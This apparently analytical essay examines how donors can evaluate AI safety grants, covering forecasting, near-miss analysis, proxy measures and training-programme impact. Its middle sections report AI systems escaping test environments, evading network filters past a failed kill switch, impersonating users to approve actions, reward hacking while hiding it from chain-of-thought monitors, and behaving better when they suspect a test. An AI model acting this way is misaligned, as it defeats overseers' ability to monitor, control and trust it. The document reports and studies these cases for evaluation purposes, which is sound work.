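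The best question that mattered to both sides was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap between them by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Individuals' estimates could move further on questions chosen for each person. For at least half of each group, there was a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The institute gives the example of two imaginary people who each think some event has a 20% chance of happening. The first puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, and would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. The second puts the risk at 1%, and would rise to 3.4% or drop to 0.4%, so the second person's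 highest estimate would still be below the first person's lowest.

The concerned group also cared most about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. They differed because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, putting the chance of some severe harm from AI at 30% and 40%.

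Commenters disagreed about what to conclude. David, a superforecaster, argued that a long argument which fails to persuade careful, well-calibrated people is probably weak. A member of the concerned group replied that the institute had picked these people because they were sceptical. Another commenter thought the definition of catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes to fear. That commenter expected most AI takeovers to leave many people alive under AI control.

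### Forecasting the results of grants

Funders have an easier forecasting problem in predicting what their own grantees will do. By March 2022, staff at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had made 2,850 such predictions and scored 743 as true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The staff scored 0.217, where a perfect forecaster would score 0 and one who always says 50% would score 0.25.

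The forecasts were fairly well calibrated: events given a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. They were less good at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Predictions made with over 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. Prieto says that staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes and usually scored their own. GiveWell similarly scored 198 of its own forecasts and judged the result reasonable.

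Staff predicted that a grantee would hire analysts within three months, or win more than 20 promises from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. Some predictions were about opinions, such as an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, or a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the work "very good". None of these predictions measures a change in risk. With accurate forecasts of this kind, from people or machines, a donor would know whether an AI safety group will do what it promised, but would still have to judge whether that makes a catastrophe less likely.

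### Learning from near misses

A good objection to this argument is that engineers estimate the risk of very rare disasters by studying near misses.

In 1979, after Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to study accident "precursors", events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Plants must by law report every failure of a safety function, and resident inspectors would notice if they didn't. For the first study, covering 1969 to 1979, analysts read about 19,400 reports and identified 169 precursors. They put each one into an event tree, a diagram of the steps between a fault and an accident. They estimated the probability of each branch from how often that kind of equipment had failed when needed, then combined the branches to calculate the chance that the event would have ended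 in core damage.

Adding up these chances and dividing by the years of operation gives an accident rate. If 500 reactor-years produced ten precursors, each with a 1-in-200 chance of core damage, the expected number of accidents would be 0.05, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. The actual rate calculated this way was one per 435 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979 and one per 6,250 for 1980 and 1981, after plants had made changes in response to Three Mile Island. Sattison is wary of reading long-run trends from these reports because their methods changed, but Wheatley and colleagues, who also used precursors, found a large fall in risk after the accident.

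If this worked for AI, it would solve much of the problem, because precursors occur early and in large numbers, and a fall in their combined probability would show that the risk had fallen.

There are now many candidates. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to their test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. On September 20, another OpenAI model got around its network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic kill switch failed, and the run went on for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security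 incidents* describes this case and many others, most of which had caused no real-world harm.

The September case would fit an event tree, with the alarm, the person, the switch and the engineers as its branches. If companies recorded every time a kill switch should have worked, and whether it did, an evaluator could measure whether a grant to improve kill switches had made them fail less often.

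But AI incidents are not recorded the way nuclear ones are. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). It finds them through posts on the social network X, so the count may have risen because AI use grew or because people became more inclined to post. Companies can also be slow to tell the people affected. OpenAI took 84 days to notify an Australian government agency that its agents had got into a Medicare statistics portal.

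Calculating a rate also requires a denominator. The nuclear programme uses reactor-years, but nobody publishes how many tasks AI agents attempt or how often their safeguards block them. The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control* gives a rough denominator for Anthropic, which at first reported three cases of unexpected internet access among thousands of tests. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audited public incident reports and evaluations and found that none recorded enough to estimate how often control fails. It proposes a standard record for every attempt, including blocked ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects such incidents but deliberately does not estimate how common they are.

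Better reporting could fix both problems, but it would not show how likely an incident is to lead to catastrophe. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, a Croatian news report, puts the observatory's count for 2026 at more than 1,600 by late summer. If each incident had a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 15%, but at 1 in 10 million it would be 0.016%. Engineers can estimate the probabilities of the later steps of a reactor accident because pumps, valves and backup generators have failed many times. No AI system has gone through the later stages of a takeover, so the evaluator would have to make up those probabilities.

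Borrowing the ratio of near misses to accidents from other fields doesn't work either. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* collects estimates from several industries, ranging from 100 to 3,000 near misses per accident. For 1,600 AI incidents, those ratios would imply between 0.5 and 16 disasters so far. But most of the incidents were clearly not near misses in that sense. In one, an AI agent took a stranger off the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists as open questions which small failures are warnings of large ones and how far we can extrapolate from them.

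Even the nuclear models have gaps. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the regulator's models, and point out that no one can prove a list of accident sequences complete. AI models might also conceal incidents. In some incidents the observatory recorded, models posed as their own users, imitating their writing to approve actions that needed a human's consent. If a model did this well enough to go unnoticed, the incident would not be counted.

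Near misses are most useful when the system stays roughly the same while the data accumulate. The US nuclear programme did not finish analysing the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1997, but the lessons could still apply to much the same reactors. AI changes too fast for that, and Claire Zabel told Trazzi that it also changes too fast for long trials. If a trial of eight years, the length in her example, had begun when ChatGPT came out, it would report in late 2030, on models that their makers had replaced years before.

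## When a near-term measure can stand in for the real outcome

A proxy is a measure available soon that people use in place of an outcome they cannot measure, or cannot measure in time. AI safety groups already report several kinds of proxy, including papers, scores on tests of AI models, job placements after a training programme and minutes of video watched.

GiveWell relies on a proxy too when it converts the number of children sleeping under bed nets into deaths averted. It can do this because researchers in five of the net trials also recorded deaths. No one has comparable data on safety papers and existential catastrophes, so anyone who converts papers into reduced risk has to justify the conversion some other way.

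### Conditions for a valid proxy

Doctors call a proxy for a patient's health a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes, and a trial that measures blood pressure can finish years earlier. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition in 1989. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, Prentice required that a valid test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it changes the real outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* lists:

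1. The treatment improves the real outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the real outcome are correlated.
4. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no further detectable effect on the real outcome.

The fourth condition, that the measure must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, is the hardest to meet. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, but treated patients still have more strokes than untreated patients with the same blood pressure. The drug must then also affect strokes by some other route. A correlation between the measure and the outcome is not enough. Smokers with stained fingers get more lung cancer, but scrubbing off the stains would not lower their risk.

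*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's standard as very high and probably unrealistic. A measure can also wrongly appear to meet the standard, because a small trial may fail to detect a treatment effect that the measure doesn't capture. For AI risk, even the first condition is a problem, because checking it requires data on the real outcome.

Economists face the same problem when they want to know the long-run effect of a policy or a product change. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several short-term measures into a "surrogate index". The analyst takes past data on people whose short-term measures and long-run outcomes are both known, and fits a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. The analyst then runs a new experiment for a short time and applies the formula to each group:

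Estimated long-run effect = average prediction for the treated group − average prediction for the comparison group

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives the three assumptions behind this method. Who gets the treatment must depend only on chance or recorded characteristics. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the short-term measures. The relation between the measures and the outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the past data.

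An evaluator can turn these standards into three questions for any proxy:

| Question | Children under nets, for child deaths | Safety papers, for existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proxy lie on the causal path? | Yes, nets stop bites | Only if somebody uses the paper |
| Does it carry the whole effect? | Nearly | No, because research can also speed up AI or influence companies privately |
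| Does the link hold for new cases? | Mostly, after adjusting for insecticide resistance | Unknown, because AI keeps changing |

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes how this made drugs that suppress extra beats look certain to save lives. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether they did.

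*Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes a trial in which researchers gave 1,498 patients who had recently had a heart attack either a placebo or one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but interim results in 1989 showed more deaths among patients taking them than among those on placebo, so the researchers stopped giving the drugs. Echt and colleagues published the final count in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers kept testing a third drug but stopped in 1992 because it also raised deaths, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

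Extra beats failed as a proxy because the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, and a count of extra beats did not include that harm.

A smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, shows how easily researchers can overlook such a result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that, among patients examined six weeks after suspected heart attacks, 8% of those on lorcainide had severe rhythm problems, compared with 38% on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The researchers called lorcainide an effective treatment for arrhythmia and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. The 8% also excludes the patients who had died, because their heart rhythms could not be recorded.

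Doctors may since have drawn too broad a lesson. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guidelines extended the warning about flecainide, without relevant data, to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease. One trial's result is only a guide to what would happen in patients unlike those who took part.

### Ways a proxy can mislead a donor

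An evaluator of AI safety work could go wrong in at least five ways:

- The proxy captures only part of the effect. If a research group persuades an AI company to test its models before release, the group's paper count stays the same.
- The proxy leaves out a harmful side effect. A method that makes AI follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell, which may bring in money for building stronger systems.
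- People optimise for the proxy. If a funder renews grants according to the number of papers, researchers have a reason to split one result into three.
- The proxy records only what is visible. Anyone can read a think tank's testimony to Congress, but a bad bill that its staff quietly talked officials out of leaves nothing to count.
- The link between the proxy and the outcome changes as AI changes. A test that catches misbehaviour in today's models may miss it in later models that recognise the test.

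The harmful side effect matters most because it can turn a good grant into a bad one. Suppose grants A and B cost the same. Grant A pays for 100 papers and grant B for 40, and each paper lowers existential risk by one unit. But grant A's research also helps companies build powerful AI sooner, which adds 90 units of risk.

| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 100 | 40 |
| Risk removed by the papers | 100 | 40 |
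| Risk added by faster AI progress | 90 | 0 |
| Net reduction in risk | 10 | 40 |

A is 2.5 times as good as B by paper count, but B is four times as good as A by net effect on risk. If the speed-up adds 110 units of risk instead of 90, A still produces 100 papers, but its net effect is −10, so funding it is worse than funding nothing.

A's net effect is also hard to estimate, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the speed-up is 99 instead of 90, an error of 10%, the net benefit falls from 10 to 1. But a donor may not need that much precision, and a rough estimate of the speed-up is more useful here than an exact count of papers. A beats B only if the speed-up is below 60, so a donor who knows only that it lies between 60 and 120 can still choose B. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a one-in-three chance that A does harm.

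Side effects do not always change which grant ranks higher. If every paper from either grant added half a unit of risk, A would be worth 50 and B 20, so the grant with more papers would still be the better one. The ranking can be wrong when the harm per paper differs between grants, and a donor can't tell from the paper count whether it does.

### What happened when Google penalised the warning signs

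Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI developers can watch this happen by recording what a model does throughout training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The score is a proxy for doing the task properly. A model that learns to get the score by a shortcut, such as changing a program's tests so that they always pass, is "reward hacking".

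Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is a useful proxy for cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, researchers at OpenAI found that a second AI model caught much more reward hacking when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced Google's account of its safety work on the model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

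| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its answers associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone judging the run by the reasoning alone would have reported a large fall in cheating. If hacks rose by the same 26% as suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that a reader of the reasoning would miss rose from 11 to 46.

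In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept writing about hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in writing about hacking, though it comes from one small run. The suspicious features of the answers are also a proxy, but a better one here because the penalty did not act on the answers.

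OpenAI researchers had already seen this pattern in March 2025, when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Thezvi thinks that monitoring a model's reasoning is getting harder anyway, perhaps partly because of indirect pressure from training.

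Goodhart's law also applies to scores for quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes models trained to write counselling replies for an automatic scorer. Without penalties, the replies filled up with patterns that the scorer rewarded, and the average number per reply almost tripled. A pattern kept spreading until the researchers added a penalty that named it. A funder that patches its criteria each time grantees find a way round them would face much the same problem.

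### When models recognise the test

OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research wanted to reduce "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They could not observe scheming directly, so they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. They trained two models to reason about a written set of rules against scheming before acting. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other model.

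The fall in covert actions would be one of the best results in the field if scheming had fallen as much, but some of the improvement may be better behaviour only in tests. The models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the training made them write this more explicitly. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions rose when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning and fell when they added them.

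The gap between tests and real use matters more as models get better at telling them apart. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI examined how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions analysed from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

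This makes recent good results hard to interpret. The security company Gray Swan put AI models through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several competitors had rates above 10%. These rates may show that training against cheating works, but an evaluator would also need evidence from ordinary use before crediting a grant with the improvement. Even if the true rate were 0.8%, an agent with 50 chances to cheat each day would cheat about once every two and a half days.

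### Safety scores that measure general ability

Many safety researchers report progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely these scores follow a model's general ability. If they follow it closely, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as a safety achievement, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

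The researchers took 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single scale on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's position on that scale as its capability score, then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one reverses the other. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

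| Benchmark | What a safer model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

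The top three tests correlate with general ability about as closely as tests of general ability correlate with one another (67.5% on average). More capable models did worse on the last two. Small changes in method can change the correlation a great deal. When the researchers compared how well models judge their own certainty, the Brier score, which Coefficient Giving's staff used to grade their forecasts, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a different measure of the same skill had a 20.1% correlation.

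A safety benchmark can measure a real improvement even when its scores correlate strongly with general ability. For example, a bigger model may in fact repeat fewer misconceptions. But companies will build bigger models without any donor's help, so a rising score is little evidence of what a safety grant added. A researcher can avoid this problem by testing a new method on models of equal ability. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

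The later paper *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) used a larger set of models and found a weaker link between capability and one measure of misaligned behaviour. Similarly capable models differed in safety depending on which organisation made them. Among models from the same organisation, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with misalignment and +0.26 with resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety training made AI agents much less vulnerable than their gains in capability would predict. Both results are encouraging for donors because they suggest that some benchmarks can detect deliberate safety work.

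It is less clear what those benchmarks measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Those meant to measure the same ability ranked models similarly, but those meant to measure the same safety property did not. The safety benchmarks may still be well built, because a property like honesty may have many parts that each need their own test. But a donor who sees a good score on one should not assume that the model would score well on the others.

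Safety standards can also change as models improve. By the reasoning in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design.

### What is left without proxies

A donor who rejects all proxies still has to choose where to give, and can rely only on the reputation of the people involved, their own account of their work, and the donor's prior. Reputation is also a proxy, but nobody has written down what it measures or checked it. Sempere used a proxy of this kind for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology by relying on the size of Open Philanthropy's grants, which reflected Open Philanthropy's opinion.

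Proxies can work well where people can check them against the real outcome. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments with the effects measured on day 63. The predictions and the measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But among the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results, the predictions identified only 79% by one count and 65% by another. Agreement can be high even when a proxy misses many changes worth launching, because most changes have little effect and neither method detects one.

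*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of customer revenue, compared ways of choosing which customers to target. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing customers directly by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. How the analyst uses early data therefore matters as much as having it. The company could wait to find out whether its proxy was right, but people working on existential risk cannot.

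Without that check, using several proxies together is the best protection, but only if they go wrong for different reasons. If each of n proxies has a typical error e, and the errors have a correlation r with one another, the typical error of their average is:

e × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

Averaging four proxies halves the error of a single proxy if their errors are unrelated. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, averaging four proxies leaves 79% of the error, and averaging a hundred still leaves 71%. Papers, citations and conference invitations have closely related errors, because fashionable research does well on all three. Grant A would probably score higher than grant B on all three, and none of them would measure the speed-up. Asking how much AI companies use the research to build better products would improve the estimate more than adding a dozen further measures of academic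 success.

Economists have a related reason to combine measures. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), including more short-term outcomes makes it easier to defend the assumption that together they capture the whole long-term effect. But the paper also warns that hidden factors affecting both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome can make a harmful change look good in the short run. For example, a product change might raise customers' engagement but eventually drive more of them away.

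Proxies are also useful when they disagree. In Google's training run, words about hacking fell while suspicious features of the answers rose, and that disagreement exposed the problem. A donor can get a similar warning by keeping one measure that grantees gain nothing by improving, such as having an outside researcher rerun a few randomly chosen experiments. The donor also needs at least one measure that could reveal harm. For grant A, choosing that measure requires suspecting that the research might speed up AI, and a list of 100 papers would give a donor without knowledge of the field no reason to suspect it.

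## Counterfactual impact, tested on programmes that train researchers

Unlike research groups, which count papers, training programmes count people, and their main reported result is usually the share of past participants who now work in AI safety. But a donor's money buys only a programme's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme.

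Suppose a programme costs $2 million and trains 100 people, 80 of whom go on to AI safety jobs. If 60 of the 100 would have entered the field anyway, the programme added 20 people. Its output is 80 placements at $25,000 each, and its counterfactual impact is 20 placements at $100,000 each.

Even 20 may be too many. Probably Good (2023), which advises people on careers, points out that a doctor saves fewer lives than it seems, because other doctors would have taken on some of the work. If equally good applicants would otherwise have filled half of the 20 jobs, the field grew by only 10 people.

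The donor also has to allow for other funders, as GiveWell did in Ituri. If there is a 50% chance that another funder would have covered the $2 million, the donor adds 5 people on average through this programme. But if that funder's next-best project would have added 6 people, the donor gets credit for another 3 on average, for a total of 8. Fungibility therefore reduces a donor's effect but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

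| What the donor counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Placements | 80 | $25,000 |
| Placements that would not have happened otherwise | 20 | $100,000 |
| Growth of the field, if others would have filled half of those jobs | 10 | $200,000 |
| The donor's own effect, allowing for the other funder | 8 | $250,000 |

Attribution, the division of credit among several contributors, is a separate problem. A researcher might enter the field after an online course, a fellowship and a travel grant. If they would have given up without any one of these, each organisation can truthfully report one additional researcher, and a donor who adds up the reports gets three. If any one of them alone would have been enough, none made a difference on its own, and the reports add up to zero. Counterfactual figures can guide a decision about one grant, but adding them up across a field does not give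 a reliable total.

### Counting research in quality-adjusted years

The most detailed public models of training programmes come from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that has run several such programmes. It commissioned the models in 2023 to help it choose where to spend, and published the code.

The models measure everything in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. CAIS converts all other research into this unit with weights:

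| Weight | Values |
|---|---|
| Role | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | 1 for the average machine-learning researcher |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness 1, "trojans" (hidden triggers planted in a model) 10, research with little bearing on safety 0 |
| Time | 20% less for each year of delay |

For each participant, the modellers calculate:

QARYs = role × ability × the total over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

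The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates the research participants would do with and without a programme, and counts the difference. Its simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and would then do 58 years of robustness research instead of irrelevant research. Before any discounting, that comes to 1.16 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per student, or 58 per $1 million spent on the programme.

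With all the weights in place, the results were:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for selected high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
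| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: paying a very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

A QARY costs about $209,000 through the Atlas Fellowship and $35 through the social event. The Atlas figure is partly unfair because the fellowship had aims beyond AI safety research and CAIS had not discussed the inputs with its main organisers.

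### Where the 29,000 comes from

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) estimates the social event's QARYs in stages. The event cost about $15 a head, and CAIS counted anyone who stayed longer than five minutes as an attendee. If each attendee moves 1% of a 60-year career into robustness research, the event produces 180 QARYs. Many attendees were professors, so counting each professor as ten scientists raises this to 400. Replacing the 1% with CAIS's own estimate of how attendees' topics changed raises it to 2,100. Adjusting for ageing, people leaving AI and the yearly discount then cuts it to 150.

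The estimate of how attendees' research topics change matters most. A reader who checked the code found that this estimate raised the average relevance of an attendee's research from 0.206 to 0.257. The code also appeared to divide by 400 attendees in one place but simulate about 312 in another. The reader was surprised that a social event could be worth half a research year per person.

The assumption is less strange when restated as a number of people. A rise of 0.05 would result if about one attendee in 200 switched permanently from irrelevant research to a topic weighted at 10, which means one or two of the 312 attendees. But nobody tracked the attendees afterwards to see whether any switched. The estimate came from asking people who ran such programmes what they believed, which CAIS itself calls "not a robust method" for such an important number.

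The event would be as cost-effective as paying the scientist even if the shift were 170 times smaller, so a donor who thinks CAIS exaggerated it a hundredfold should still prefer the event. But the event would be worth nothing to a donor who thinks that nobody changes research topic after a conference social. A donor with $1 million also can't buy 29,000 QARYs, because the estimate is for one $5,200 event and CAIS expects socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

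Relevance weights can change the other results as much. CAIS modelled a hypothetical prize like the trojan one, but with $15,000 less in awards and a different topic, making AI averse to seeking power, which it gives a weight of 100. The estimate rose from 390 to 9,900. CAIS says that two plausible views of which topics matter could give answers more than a thousandfold apart.

### A research year eight years from now

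An undergraduate who joins a programme today may finish a PhD in about eight years. At a 20% yearly discount, a research year at that point is worth 0.17 of one today (0.8⁸). Someone who believes that research becomes 20% more valuable each year, which is a discount rate of −20%, would put it at 4.3, or 26 times as much.

CAIS defends its discount on the grounds that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers influence a field more than later ones. It guesses that interpretability would have 20% more researchers if the field had started a year earlier. Expecting advanced AI soon also favours a high discount, because research that arrives after the danger is useless. However, the most useful safety work may need more advanced models and better concepts than anyone yet has, which would favour a lower discount.

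The dispute hardly affects the order of the three conference programmes, which all influence research straight away, but it does affect the choice between student and professional programmes. Undergraduate stipends and the trojan prize are close, at 340 and 390, and a donor with a somewhat lower discount rate would prefer the stipends. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

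### What programmes publish about themselves

MATS is a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs participants with experienced AI safety researchers, and 631 people have taken part. In June 2026 MATS advertised that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. It now reports 75% for those who finished before 2026.

These are high rates, but MATS chooses people who are likely to succeed. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 got offers. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni, 30% said they would have come without any stipend. People with that much commitment might well have found another way into the field.

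MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tested how well information fellows submitted before they started, such as their education and coding-test results, predicted whether they would publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, the prediction picked the one who published 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is generous, because the analysts built and checked the prediction on the same small groups. Even so, some of the success MATS reports is probably due to skills and background that fellows had before they started.

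Asking alumni directly has its own problems. Only 46% (72 people) answered the 2024 survey, and 78% of them were working on alignment. Depending on how many non-respondents were too, the true share could be from 36% to 90%. On another question, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but someone who saw only a one-in-ten chance of that could honestly answer "possibly".

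In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni told MATS that the programme had increased their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé and 21 that it had given them a reference from a mentor. A stronger résumé helps a person get a job instead of someone else, and whether the field gains depends on how hard the job was to fill. **Talent Constraints in AI Safety** describes senior people as scarce and the published evidence on hiring as full of gaps. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, so junior researchers are probably the easiest to replace.

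MATS's leaders have a fair answer to some of this. They say the programme's main goal is to get talented people into the field faster, which a placement rate does not measure. In the example above, if the 60 people who would have entered anyway did so six months sooner, the programme added 30 research years, besides the work of the 20 people who would not otherwise have entered. Those 20 would contribute 100 research years if five useful years remain before advanced AI, but only 40 if two remain. Speed therefore accounts for a larger share of the programme's value when less time is left.

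In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety checked what 17 training programmes, including MATS, publish about their results. Donors had put at least $70 million into such programmes. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for their surveys, and one gave its full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or saying how many graduates it had counted.

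Funders may have evidence they haven't published. **The case for AI safety capacity-building work**, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, cites the funder's surveys and many conversations with people in the field as evidence that past programmes had large effects. But these people can report what influenced them more reliably than what they would have done otherwise.

### An outside estimate for AI Safety Camp

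AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into mentored project teams for a few weeks, is one of the few programmes to have paid for an outside assessment and published it. It hired Arb Research, a consultancy with two directors who had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked for people who became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

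Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants from three camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before their camp but did so afterwards, not counting camp projects. Excluding people with earlier research experience in related fields left 8 who had plausibly changed course. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp, and 4 of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal. If nobody else felt the same, that is 4 out of 249.

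| Estimate | Share converted | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| New to publishing after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900–$14,000 |
| Same, without earlier research experience | 7.9% | $7,600–$38,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, counting non-respondents as no | 1.6% | $37,500–$187,500 |

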